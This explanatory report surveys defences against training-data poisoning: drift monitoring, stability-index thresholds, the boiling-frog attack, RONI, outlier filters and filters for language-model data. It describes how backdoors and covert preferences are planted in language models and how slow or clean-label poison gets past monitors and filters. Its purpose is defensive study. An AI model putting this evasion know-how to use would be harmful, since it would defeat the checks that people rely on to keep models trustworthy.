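Even when strangers can change a public dataset unnoticed, a developer can avoid it only if it has a replacement, and developers of large language models have nothing comparable. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters needs 11 trillion tokens of text. If a company's 1,000 employees each wrote 20 emails of 200 tokens every working day, they would produce about a billion tokens a year. Even the 13-billion-parameter model in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, which trained on 260 billion tokens, would need about 260 years of those emails.

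Most companies would instead download a pretrained model and adapt it to their own data. This does not avoid public data, because the model has already been trained on them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) therefore treats poisoning through web data as a weakness of the whole supply chain, from data collection to the working model. Datasets can also inherit poison from other datasets. LAION-Aesthetics, a popular collection of attractive pictures, consists almost entirely of entries from LAION-2B-en.

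When a company adapts an existing model, some kinds of poison survive better than others. Later training mostly removed the planted brand preferences, but the command-running backdoor survived. The NSA and its partners advise companies to get assurances about the training data from the model's developer, track which models derive from which data, and be careful with any model that lacks such assurances. A company that relies on these assurances is trusting the developer's checks instead of making its own, which is reasonable if the developer has more resources and is willing to describe its checks.

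Private data can be poisoned too. The SpamBayes attack, for example, used no public dataset. Private archives are smaller, so the same number of bad examples makes up a larger share of the data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that hospitals and banks are more attractive targets because their datasets are narrower and less thoroughly checked, but it offers no evidence.

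An advantage of private data is that fewer people can change them, and the company can often find out who did. An attacker needs an insider or a break-in to alter a company's archive, which is harder to arrange than renting a domain for $60. This advantage is smaller when the archive records what strangers do.

| System | Can it do without public datasets? | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detector trained on a factory's sensor readings | Yes | Insiders and compromised machines |
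| Spam, fraud or intrusion detector trained on a company's own records | Usually | Outsiders create many of the records |
| Small image classifier trained from scratch, such as one that spots damaged products | Yes, if the company can take enough pictures | The people who take and label them |
| The same classifier built on a downloaded image model | Only partly | Whatever the downloaded model learned |
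| Malware detector | Only partly, since few companies see enough malware | Shared files and antivirus labels |
| Company chatbot built on another firm's language model | No | The other firm's web data |
| Large language model trained from scratch | No | Comments, expired domains and the open web |

Avoiding public datasets is practical mainly for narrow systems that a company trains from scratch on its own records. Public data often add little to these systems. A factory's new sensor readings, for example, resemble its own past readings more than anyone else's.

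Security detectors are a harder case, because a company that uses only its own records will have no examples of attacks that have so far hit only other companies. The company could use public datasets only for testing. Poisoned test data cannot plant a backdoor in the detector, but they could make a weak detector look good or lead the company to choose the wrong one.

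## Monitoring data quality, and telling drift from attack

A company that trains only on its own records still has to notice when those records change. Monitoring means measuring each new batch of data, comparing the results with those from earlier batches and raising an alarm if the difference is too large. The company can do this without knowing what an attack would look like, and the same alarms catch broken software. The hard part is working out whether an alarm was caused by an attacker, a fault or an ordinary change in the world.

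### What to measure

The simplest check compares each record with a schema, which lists the fields a record should contain and the type of value each should hold. A payment record might need an account number, a time and an amount in euros. A program can reject any record with text in the amount field, and stop the import if a field disappears. The other common measures describe a whole batch of records.

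| Measure | Change that would raise an alarm | Poison that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | A software update renames the "sender" field | Any well-formed record |
| Missing values | Messages without a sender rise from 1% to 15% | Complete records |
| Volume per source | One mailbox supplies 4,000 messages instead of 400 | Poison spread over many accounts |
| Label balance | Spam rises from 50% to 65% of the archive | Equal numbers of false labels in each direction |
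| Distance from a reference dataset | The share of mail from strangers doubles | A small number of poisoned records |

Suppose an insider relabels 200 spam messages as legitimate and 200 legitimate messages as spam. The archive's volume, label balance and words stay the same, and only the connection between words and labels changes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a change in the inputs "virtual drift" and a change in the connection between inputs and labels "real drift", and notes that detecting real drift typically takes labelled data. The company could look for real drift by measuring label balance within small groups, such as the share of each supplier's emails labelled spam.

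Whether monitoring reveals an attack can depend on what it measures. In the SpamBayes experiment, the 101 dictionary messages would have raised the share of spam from 50% to 50.5%, too small a change to trigger any sensible alarm, but a simple word count would have exposed them.

### The population stability index

Banks and other companies often use the population stability index to condense the difference between two distributions into one number. The company divides its data into groups and works out each group's share of the reference data and of the new data. For each group, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one. The index is the sum of these products:

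PSI = Σ (new − old) × ln(new / old)

The table applies this to a company that groups its mail by sender.

| Sender | Reference share | New share | Change | ln(new / old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Known suppliers | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strangers | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

The change and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product can be negative, and a rise in one group cannot cancel out a fall in another. For a numerical feature, such as message length, the company first cuts the range into intervals, often ten that each hold a tenth of the reference data. If an interval held no reference data, the logarithm would be infinite, so software usually replaces the zero with a very small share.

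### Choosing an alarm threshold

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, gives 0.2 as the standard industry threshold for the index, so the change in the table, at 0.063, would raise no alarm. If the shares moved to 30%, 30% and 40%, the index would be 0.24. The share of mail from strangers therefore has to roughly double to trigger an alarm.

A fixed threshold raises many false alarms when batches are small. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features, drawing each day's batch at random from the reference data so that every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it raised one on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 or more on none. Random sampling explains much of this, because with ten intervals and a large reference dataset, it alone produces an average index of about 9 divided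 by the number of new records, which is 0.18 for a batch of 50.

A company can instead set each threshold from its own history. It calculates the index for each of the past 100 weeks and picks a value that only one of them exceeded. This allows for noisy features and small batches, but if an attack was already under way during those weeks, its effects will be counted as normal variation.

Running more checks also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the company tracks 40 independent measures and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is 33%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of checks but makes smaller changes easier to miss. Singh reports that the correction cut false alarms substantially, but his tables show identical counts with and without it,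 so the experiment is weak evidence that it helps.

A test can raise few false alarms and still miss most real changes. Singh also shifted the ages in the census data by between 5 and 20 years, gradually over ten days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, caught the change on up to 90% of the affected days. A more elaborate test that compares all the features at once also raised very few false alarms, but it detected almost none of the shifts.

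Even a well-chosen threshold lets small amounts of poison through. Suppose dictionary emails make up 1% of the new mail and all fall into a length interval that previously held 0.01% of mail. The index would be about 0.046, less than a quarter of the usual threshold, although 1% was enough to cripple SpamBayes. A backdoor that needs 0.005% of the training data would keep the index near zero.

### The rule in the 2025 guidance

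In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partner agencies call it crucial to distinguish drift from poisoning. They say gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while changes that are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" are more likely to come from somebody trying to compromise the model. They reason that attackers often want to change a model's behaviour quickly and by a large amount.

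Some of the causes of drift that the agencies list can produce abrupt change. If an upstream system switched from miles to kilometres, every recorded distance would rise by 61% overnight. After a merger, staff may start opening files they never used before. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* treats abrupt change, which completes at once, as an ordinary type of drift, alongside gradual drift, in which the old and new patterns coexist for a while, and incremental drift, in which a single pattern evolves continuously.

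Harmless abrupt changes may also be far more common than attacks. Suppose a company sees 25 sudden changes in a year, 24 caused by software updates, holidays and sales campaigns and one by an attacker. Treating every change as an attack would be wrong 96% of the time. The rule could still be a reasonable way to decide which alarm to investigate first, since a sudden change usually deserves a quick look whatever its cause.

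The more dangerous mistake is to dismiss a gradual change as drift, because the attacker chooses the pace.

### The boiling-frog experiment

Researchers at Berkeley tested a slow attack on a detector that retrains every week. They named it after the folk tale of a frog that stays in a pot of water because the water heats so slowly. Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) describes the design and summarises the results.

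The detector monitors a backbone network, the long-distance lines that carry traffic between regional hubs. It is meant to identify denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, while the flood is still crossing the network. The researchers modelled it on Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs, where the detector would measure traffic on 54 links every five minutes.

Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns describe most of it. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for the most variation, then subtracts them from each new measurement. If a large amount of traffic is left over, it raises an alarm.

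An attacker can exploit the emphasis on variation by sending extra traffic along the route they plan to flood, and sending more of it when the link is already busy. As traffic on that route varies more, the detector comes to treat the variation as a normal pattern. A later flood along the same route then leaves little unexplained traffic, so the detector raises no alarm.

In the experiment, the detector retrained each week on only the previous week's traffic, after discarding every five-minute interval it had flagged as abnormal. The first week was clean. After that, the attacker added extra traffic every week, so that average traffic on the attacked links grew by a factor of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 or 1.15 a week. The researchers then simulated floods. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of them.

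| Weekly growth | Floods missed by the ordinary detector | Floods missed by a robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rises slowly over many weeks | Under 20% after ten weeks |
| 2% | More than 50% after ten weeks | Under 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% | More than 70% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |

The data cleaning did little to help the ordinary detector. Under the three slower schedules, it discarded only about 5% of the poisoned traffic each week. Under the fastest, it discarded much more at first, but after a month the share had fallen to the same level. The detector that did the cleaning had trained on the previous week's poison, so each week it accepted a little more.

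To make the detector miss half of the floods after a single week of poisoning, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18%. Three weekly rises of 5% compound to about 16%, so the slow attack needs almost as much extra traffic. Its advantage is that each week looks much like the one before.

The robust version, Antidote, measures variation with medians, which a few extreme intervals cannot change much. It discarded about 9% of the poisoned traffic under the slow schedules. Under the fast schedules, it discarded more each week until the attack lost most of its effect. But it still missed more floods over the weeks against a patient attacker, though the increase seemed to level off eventually.

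These tests used simulated traffic, which was steadier than real traffic. The researchers had six months of real Abilene data, but it changed so much that the detector often worked poorly from one week to the next even without an attacker. Nelson argues that a detector vulnerable under ideal conditions is probably vulnerable under realistic ones too. That seems right, but the exact percentages and numbers of weeks may not carry over to a real network.

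### Comparing with last week or with a fixed baseline

A monitor that compares each week with the last has the same weakness as the detector. Suppose it raises an alarm when traffic on a link is more than 20% above the previous week's. An attacker who increases traffic by 5% each week will never trigger it, although traffic reaches 2.65 times its original level after 20 weeks (1.05^20).

A fixed baseline, such as the average of a month that somebody has checked carefully, reveals the accumulated change. With the same 20% limit, an alarm would go off in week 4 if traffic grew by 5% a week, in week 10 at 2% and in week 19 at 1%. Even these alarms may come too late. In the boiling-frog experiment, growth of 5% a week made the detector miss half of the floods by week 3, when traffic was only 16% above its starting level. A fixed baseline restricts how far an attacker can push the data in total,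 so the company has to set the limit below the level at which the model fails.

A healthy business that processes 1% more payments every week will also pass the 20% limit in week 19, and the alarm will then go off every week. After a year its volume will be 68% above the baseline. Staff will soon ignore the alarm, raise the limit or reset the baseline to the latest data, and a reset builds any poison in those data into the baseline.

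Running both comparisons is a sensible compromise, because the comparison with last week catches sudden faults and the fixed baseline catches slow changes. A company with seasonal business can add a comparison with the same week of the previous year. The company should move the fixed baseline forward only after someone has explained why the data changed, and it should sign each approved baseline like any other stored data.

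The baseline also has to be clean. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* develops a statistical test that compares new items with a dataset known to be clean, and finds the test practical for protecting that dataset as it grows. Its theory does not establish how much clean data the test needs, so a company cannot yet calculate a safe minimum.

### Better clues than speed

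A company can learn more from where a change occurs than from how fast it happens. Real growth usually affects many links, customers or suppliers at once. In the boiling-frog attack, the extra traffic followed only one of the 144 routes between the network's hubs. A 5% rise on one route barely changes the total, but it stands out if the other routes are flat for the same three weeks. The company should calculate its measures separately for each source and compare the results. An attacker who controls many sources can spread the change more evenly, which is another reason to make new sources hard to create.

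The company should also keep a dated list of its own software updates, mergers, price changes and campaigns. A matching date does not prove that an event caused a change in the data, since an attacker could wait for a busy week. Sometimes the company can test the explanation. If it suspects a switch from miles to kilometres, it can divide the new distances by 1.609 and recalculate the stability index. If the index falls back almost to zero, the switch explains the change. If it does not, something else has also changed.

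A network operator could also test the model itself after each weekly retraining by simulating floods on every route, as the researchers did to measure the damage. The share of missed floods rose from 3.67% to 50% in three weeks at 5% growth, which such a test would reveal however normal the traffic looked. The operator should compare each result with the first trusted model's, because a decline from week to week could again be too small to notice. These tests cover only the attacks that the operator thinks of, so they would miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

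### How much old data to keep

The detector in the boiling-frog experiment trained on only one week of data, so poison quickly made up a large part of its training data. Keeping more old data makes an attack harder. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, calculated how much harder for a simple detector that flags anything further than a fixed distance, the radius, from the mean of its training examples.

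The attacker wants the detector to accept a target that lies well outside this radius, and uses poisoned examples to move the mean towards it. The detector discards any example more than one radius from the current mean, so the best strategy is to place each poisoned example right at the edge, in the direction of the target.

If the detector starts with *n* examples and keeps all its data, the first poisoned example moves the mean by 1/(*n* + 1) of a radius, the next by 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* poisoned examples, the mean has moved by at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii. If the detector instead drops an old example whenever it adds a new one, every poisoned example moves the mean by 1/*n* of a radius, and *i* of them move it by *i*/*n* radii.

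The table shows the poison needed when the detector starts with 1,000 examples.

| Distance to move the mean | All data kept | Fixed window of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The amount of poison needed grows exponentially with the distance when the detector keeps all past data, but only in proportion to the distance when it uses a fixed window. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old example closest to each new one, to preserve variety in the data. This helped when the data had only a few features, but the advantage shrank as the number of features grew.

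A detector that keeps all its training data also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate change. If it collects 1,000 records a week, it will have 104,000 after two years, and each new week's records will make up less than 1% of the total. A new but legitimate way of working would need another two years to supply half of the training data. Huang and colleagues describe the same trade-off, and in 2011 they considered secure retraining in general an open problem.

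Limiting the attacker's share of the data avoids some of this conflict. Kloft and Laskov showed that if a share *ν* of incoming examples is poisoned, the mean of a fixed-window detector moves on average by at most *ν*/(1 − *ν*) radii, however long the attack lasts. This limit is 0.05 radii for a share of 5%, 0.25 for 20% and 1 for 50%. The result assumes that the honest data do not drift and that the detector accepts all of them. It supports capping how much each source can contribute, at least against attacks that work by shifting an average.

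A company can lower the attacker's share further by reserving part of every training set for old, reviewed data. Suppose half comes from a fixed archive and an attacker controls 20% of the recent half. The attacker's share of the whole is then 10%, and by the same formula the limit falls from 0.25 radii to 0.11. But with the archive, the mean would also move only half as far as it should when honest behaviour changes.

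### Monitoring in practice

Companies seem to struggle with alarms even before they consider attackers. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 people who work with such systems. Respondents found it hard to set up monitoring tools and choose thresholds, and said that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alarms.

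*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, counts 15 sources that report problems with alert quality or thresholds, and nine that report difficulty distinguishing or measuring drift. It calls for better ways to tell genuine shifts from seasonal patterns, batch effects and noise. That list omits attacks, which may mean that developers design most monitoring tools for faults and drift.

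Security data are especially hard to monitor. Ceschin and colleagues found that drift detectors do not work as intended in realistic security experiments, and they call for new methods that allow for late labels and rare attacks. Many drift detectors watch a model's error rate, which nobody can calculate until the true labels arrive. For payments, that can mean waiting weeks for customers to dispute a charge. Rare attacks also barely change the error rate. If a fraud detector used to miss two frauds in every 10,000 payments and now misses six, its error rate has risen by only 0.04 percentage points.

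*Online AutoML* (2026) used a drift detector in an experiment with poisoned data from networks of connected devices. The detector tracked the spacing of a model's errors. Only a small minority of its alarms coincided with poisoning, and when the poison consisted of false labels, there was no clear overlap. The paper warns against treating drift as conclusive proof of poisoning. The absence of an alarm does not prove that a company's data are clean either.

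Drift monitoring can also give an attacker a way in if the company retrains on whatever looks most unusual. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied malware detectors retrained this way. A drift detector picks out the new files that least resemble the training data, a person inspects them, and the company adds them to the next training set. In most of the tests, the drift detector could pick up to 500 files, or about 8% of the 6,212 new files in one of the two collections.

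An attacker who wants to slip malware past this system has to fool the malware detector and also keep the file out of those 500. Poisoning the system instead requires a file unusual enough for the drift detector to select. The researchers added a trigger to harmless programs, so a person who inspected one would correctly label it benign and the trigger would enter the training set with that label. They assumed that every file added in retraining came from the attacker, which favours the attacker.

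They found cases in which an attack that worked on the malware detector worked poorly on the drift detector, so a drift detector can sometimes add protection. To reduce the risk of poisoning, the company could choose some of the new training files at random instead of by how unusual they are. It could also apply its usual limit on each source to the files that the drift detector selects, so that one uploader cannot supply most of the 500.

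## Removing suspicious examples before training

Unlike monitoring, which describes a whole dataset, filtering decides whether to keep each example. Monitoring message length could reveal that a batch of SpamBayes dictionary emails had arrived, but a filter would remove the individual emails before training. The company would not need to know who sent them, but it would lose any clean messages that the filter removed by mistake.

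A filter should be scored on its detection rate, the share of poisoned examples it removes, and its false-removal rate, the share of clean examples it removes. Both are needed, since a filter that deleted everything would have a perfect detection rate.

When poison is rare, a filter can remove far more clean documents than poisoned ones. Suppose 250 of 155 million documents are poisoned, and a filter removes 90% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones. It deletes 225 poisoned documents and about 1.55 million clean ones. A developer could tolerate losing 1% of its web text, but nobody could review the discarded documents by hand, because only about one in 6,900 would be poisoned.

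### Filters that look for unusual examples

The simplest filters remove outliers, the examples that differ most from the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five of them. Each filter scores every example and drops the 5% with the highest scores in each class, such as spam or legitimate mail.

| Filter | What the score measures for a spam message |
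|---|---|
| Distance from the class centre | How far the message lies from the average spam message |
| Distance along the line between centres | The same, but counting only the differences that separate spam from honest mail |
| Poor fit | How badly a model trained on all the data predicts the message's label |
| Unexplained remainder | How much of the message is left over after subtracting the few patterns that describe most of the data |
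| Distance from neighbours | How far the message lies from its fifth-nearest example |

A dictionary email contains some 90,000 words, so it lies far from the average spam message. If a company has 5,000 ordinary spam messages and 101 dictionary emails, the first filter drops the 5% farthest from the average, or 255 messages. These should be all 101 dictionary emails and 154 ordinary messages, about 3% of the ordinary spam.

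The neighbour filter would do worse on the same attack. If the 101 dictionary emails are identical, each has 100 copies of itself at a distance of zero, so none of them looks isolated.

All five filters are based on the assumption that harmful examples look unusual, since examples much like the clean data would barely change the model. But some unusual examples are harmless, such as the first emails from a new customer who writes in Portuguese, and an attacker who knows that a company uses such a filter can choose harmful examples that look ordinary.

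### Reject on Negative Impact

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which Nelson describes in his 2010 dissertation, ignores how unusual an example looks and measures the damage it does. To test a candidate message, the company takes four steps:

1. It trains a small spam filter on 100 trusted messages and counts how many of 100 other trusted messages, the quiz set, the filter classifies correctly.
2. It adds the candidate to the training messages, retrains the filter and repeats the quiz.
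3. It does the same with two more random pairs of training and quiz sets, and averages the changes.
4. It rejects the candidate if accuracy on honest mail or on spam has fallen by much more than normal.

To find out what is normal, the company runs the same test on 50 messages it already trusts. It rejects any candidate whose effect is more than three standard deviations below the median for those 50. The small training sets make the test more sensitive, because a single message can visibly change a filter trained on 100 messages but usually not one trained on 10,000.

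Nelson first tried RONI on 1,000 ordinary messages with no attack. It wrongly rejected 2.8% of the honest messages and 3.1% of the spam. Training without the rejected messages lowered the share of honest mail that the filter classified correctly from 98% to 95% (one of his tables gives 97% as the starting figure). The share of spam it classified correctly rose from 80% to 87%, apparently because training on some ordinary messages does the filter more harm than good. Most users would probably dislike this trade, since losing an invoice is worse than seeing an extra advert. However, the filter marked nearly all of the misclassified honest mail "unsure", and only 0.3% of all honest mail as spam.

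RONI rejected every dictionary email by a wide margin, since each one changed the test results by more than five standard deviations from the median. When the attacker used the list of common Usenet words, RONI raised the share of honest mail that reached the inbox from 47% to 95%.

RONI was much less effective against focused attacks, which aim to block one particular message. It rejected only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them.

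| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets delivered without RONI | Targets delivered with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Nelson's likely explanation is that the quiz set contained nothing similar to the target. A dictionary email damages how the filter judges almost all honest mail, so any quiz will reveal it, whereas an email full of words from one contract bid damages only the filter's judgement of messages that resemble that bid. The company could add old bids to the quiz set, but this would protect only the kinds of message that somebody thought to include.

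### What the test costs

Testing 1,000 candidates with three pairs of sets takes about 3,000 retrainings, which is practical for a filter that counts words. Testing a single document for a language model with 13 billion parameters would cost $67,500, at the earlier rough estimate of $22,500 per training run.

A developer could run RONI with less compute by using a much smaller model or by testing documents in large batches. But a small model may not learn the same things as a large one, and one poisoned document in a batch of 10,000 might not change the result noticeably. RONI would probably miss backdoors even if retraining took no compute, because the harm would show up only if the examples used to check the model happened to contain the trigger.

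RONI also needs trusted data. Nelson's version used about 1,000 messages for the training, quiz and calibration sets. At 20 seconds per message, a person could check them all in less than six hours, which most companies could manage. The checks have to continue, though, because spam changes. Nelson warns that RONI may reject correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam because they look more like honest mail than like old spam. The spam filter would then be slower to learn about the newest campaigns.

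### How outlier filters failed against a prepared attacker

Earlier poisoning attacks were mostly designed without considering filters. Koh and colleagues found that five outlier filters stopped all the existing attacks they tried. They then designed attacks to get past the filters, letting the attacker add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, or about 124 messages for a spam dataset of 4,137. The models were linear classifiers, which add up a weighted score for each feature.

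The table gives the error rate when the defender used whichever filter worked best against the attack.

| Task | Training examples | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Telling dogs from fish in pictures | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Detecting spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
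| Judging whether film reviews are positive | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

The filters failed partly because a few examples can sway three of them (poor fit, unexplained remainder and distance from neighbours). When an attacker places poisoned examples close together, each has near neighbours, and training strongly pushes the model to fit the whole group. Removing exact duplicates would not solve this, because the attacker can vary each copy slightly.

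The two filters based on class centres are more stable, since 3% of the data can't move an average far. But they only set a maximum distance, and the attacker can calculate which examples do the most damage while staying within it. On spam and film reviews, that limit still allowed a damaging attack.

A company could address the first weakness by measuring each new example's distance only from neighbours in a trusted dataset, so that poisoned examples could not make one another look normal. This would not help with the second weakness. Koh and colleagues found that their attack on the spam data was still very successful when they designed it to stay within limits calculated from clean data alone.

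Some of the filters helped. Without the distance limit, an attacker could change the model arbitrarily, and the poor-fit filter reduced the spam error by a few percentage points. The neighbour and unexplained-remainder filters added nothing. On the handwritten digits, earlier work had shown that the two centre-based filters strictly limit the damage from small amounts of poison. With 30% poison, however, another attack raised the error there by 39 percentage points.

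The experiment also favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. When the defender secretly used a different training method, the poor-fit filter reduced the damage substantially, but the attacks still worked against the other four filters. That gives a company some reason to keep its filter settings secret.

These results come from small linear models, and Koh and colleagues did not test RONI. Their attack on film reviews would need 750 poisoned examples, each of which might do too little damage to be noticed when candidates are tested one at a time. Their main lesson still holds, which is that a filter that stops attacks designed without it in mind may fail once an attacker takes it into account.

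### Correctly labelled poison

A person might spot the poison in those experiments, because a list of word counts chosen by a computer may not match any readable email, and its label could be plainly wrong. Human review would therefore catch some examples that automatic filters miss.

In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples have labels that a careful expert would agree with. The attacker does not need access to the labels, because they can put an example where the company will collect it and wait for someone to label it honestly. One method adds a trigger too subtle to arouse suspicion. Another changes a genuine example so little that its proper label stays the same. Attacks on a single target can need few examples, and Koh and colleagues cite one that might take about 50.

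The SpamBayes dictionary emails belong in this category because they really are spam. Nelson also tested the opposite case, which he calls pseudospam. These messages contain ordinary text, such as a newspaper article, but have the technical headers of the attacker's spam. Staff might reasonably file one as legitimate mail. The filter then learns to associate the headers with legitimate mail and lets in the attacker's later adverts.

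Before the attack, the filter failed to mark about 10% of the attacker's spam as spam. When pseudospam made up 1% of the training set, it failed to mark more than 80%. The experiment assumed that staff would label the pseudospam as legitimate, which Nelson considers less likely than staff correctly labelling dictionary emails as spam.

Pseudospam works because reviewers judge a message by its text, while the model also learns from its headers. A company could reduce this problem by showing reviewers the features that most affect the model's classification. This would help with headers, but less with a neural network, whose features people often can't interpret.

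Correctly labelled poison may still be a statistical outlier, so a company benefits from checking for both wrong labels and outliers. An attacker then has to produce examples that look right to a person and also lie close to the clean data. Neither check proves that an example is safe. A person can agree with a label without knowing what a model will learn from the example.

### Filters for pretraining data

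Developers of language models already discard most of the web text they collect, mainly to improve quality and save computing time. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that rule-based filtering and the removal of duplicates reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number. The developers removed both near-identical documents and passages that recur in different documents.

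Graf and colleagues tracked their planted comments through each stage of the filtering used for the Dolma 3 dataset. The rules and source blocklists let through 28.8% of the pages containing planted comments. The language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier, a small model trained to recognise good text, passed 47.1% of what remained. Overall, 5.5% of the pages survived. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because each comment was on a different page.

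The filters removed 94.5% of poisoned pages and also 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments. They mostly remove comment pages in general and barely distinguish the poisoned ones.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted opinions survived because the rewritten text kept the original meaning.

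Crudely poisoned documents are easier to remove. *Winter Soldier* (2025) made no attempt to disguise its poisoned documents, and a ready-made quality classifier from Nvidia rated all of them low quality. The paper also suggests a perplexity filter, which would discard text that a language model predicts very poorly. Such filters might catch the gibberish documents in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, but they would be less likely to catch a document that switches into fluent German.

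Source lists exclude text based on who published it rather than what it says. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers used blocklists of web domains linked to propaganda and disinformation. They also dropped sites with more than four subdomains, which are often spam. For Russian, they sorted the text into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This also removes honest Russian writing on those subjects. Blocklists work only against publishers already identified, and they would not stop a comment planted on a reputable site.

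No one seems to have published detection rates for source lists alone. The nearest figure is the 28.8% of Graf and colleagues' comments that passed the combined rules and blocklists, but those comments were not designed to come from suspicious domains.

### Filters for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so developers can check them more carefully, such as by having another language model read every example. *Phantom Transfer* tested such checks on several kinds of poison. In one dataset, the trigger was an obvious made-up word. A filter that compares word frequencies in the new data with those in a reference dataset found every poisoned example and removed no clean ones. A language-model judge also found every poisoned example, but it removed 6% of the others, some of which were objectionable for different reasons.

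The same checks failed on covert poison, which consisted of short, ordinary answers to ordinary questions that made a model favour a chosen subject. Neither check removed more than about 5% of it, roughly what they removed from clean data. Even when the researchers gave the judge an exact description of the attack and its target, it flagged at most 5.8% of the poison. Having another model paraphrase every answer weakened the effect somewhat but did not reliably remove it.

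By default, every example in these datasets was poisoned, which is more like buying data from a dishonest supplier than having an outsider slip in a few examples. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) studied poison that taught a 7-billion-parameter model to refuse certain requests. The poison made up 1% of 10,000 training examples. Removing the 50% of examples that the model fitted worst removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. Refusing is easier for a model to learn than writing a full answer, so the poisoned examples did not stand out as hard to fit.

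*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text and a language-model judge on examples that outsiders might contribute. The detectors examined the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together. Most combinations found no poisoned examples, because the poison resembled normal, relevant contributions.

The table compares the tests that give both rates. For planted comments, the clean examples are pages with ordinary comments.

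| Test | Poison | Filter | Poison removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | Planted web comments | Full pretraining process | 94.5% | 92.8% |
| *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* | Refusals | Dropping the worst-fitted half | 48% | About 50% |
| *Phantom Transfer* | Made-up trigger word | Word frequency | 100% | 0% |
| *Phantom Transfer* | Made-up trigger word | Language-model judge | 100% | 6% |
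| *Phantom Transfer* | Covert preference | Word frequency | 4–5% | 3.6% |
| *Phantom Transfer* | Covert preference | Language-model judge | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

Only the made-up word produced a large gap between the last two columns. The judge removed more of a clean dataset than of the covertly poisoned ones, so a developer relying on it would have lost good examples and kept nearly all the poisoned examples.

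Results are better for data that combine several media, such as pictures and text. *TraceGuard* (2026) introduces a filter that removed at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 poisoned datasets, whereas three existing filters removed 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on average. These figures come from the filter's developers. Given the history of outlier filters, it seems wise to wait for tests against poison designed to evade this one.

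### Searching for triggers

The word-frequency filter can find a trigger that is rare in normal text and common in the poisoned examples. It would work poorly on a trigger like the ordinary-looking file path that Hu and colleagues used. It would also be less useful on web-scale data, which contain many odd strings that appear a few hundred times for innocent reasons.

Developers can also search for triggers in the finished model, which is the only option for a company that downloaded a model without its training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and scores search methods on whether they recover the planted trigger.

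Questioning a model can reveal poison that works without a trigger. In the *Phantom Transfer* tests, a judge reading the answers suspected something in every evaluation of the models with a planted preference, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The judge did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. If a search recovers a trigger, the developer can look for it in the training data, remove the examples that contain it and trace where they came from.

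## Keeping features, parameters and training data secret

One of the five outlier filters that Koh and colleagues tested worked substantially better when the defender secretly used a different training method. This suggests that a company could protect its spam filter partly by telling outsiders less about it. The argument is that attackers need inside knowledge to design effective poison, and that the company can withhold this knowledge with almost no effort or expense.

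Secrecy can make it harder for attackers to choose which examples to add to the training data, but it does not stop them from adding examples. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that attackers usually cannot reach a stored training set but may be able to supply new data to it. For instance, they can leave malware where collectors will pick it up.

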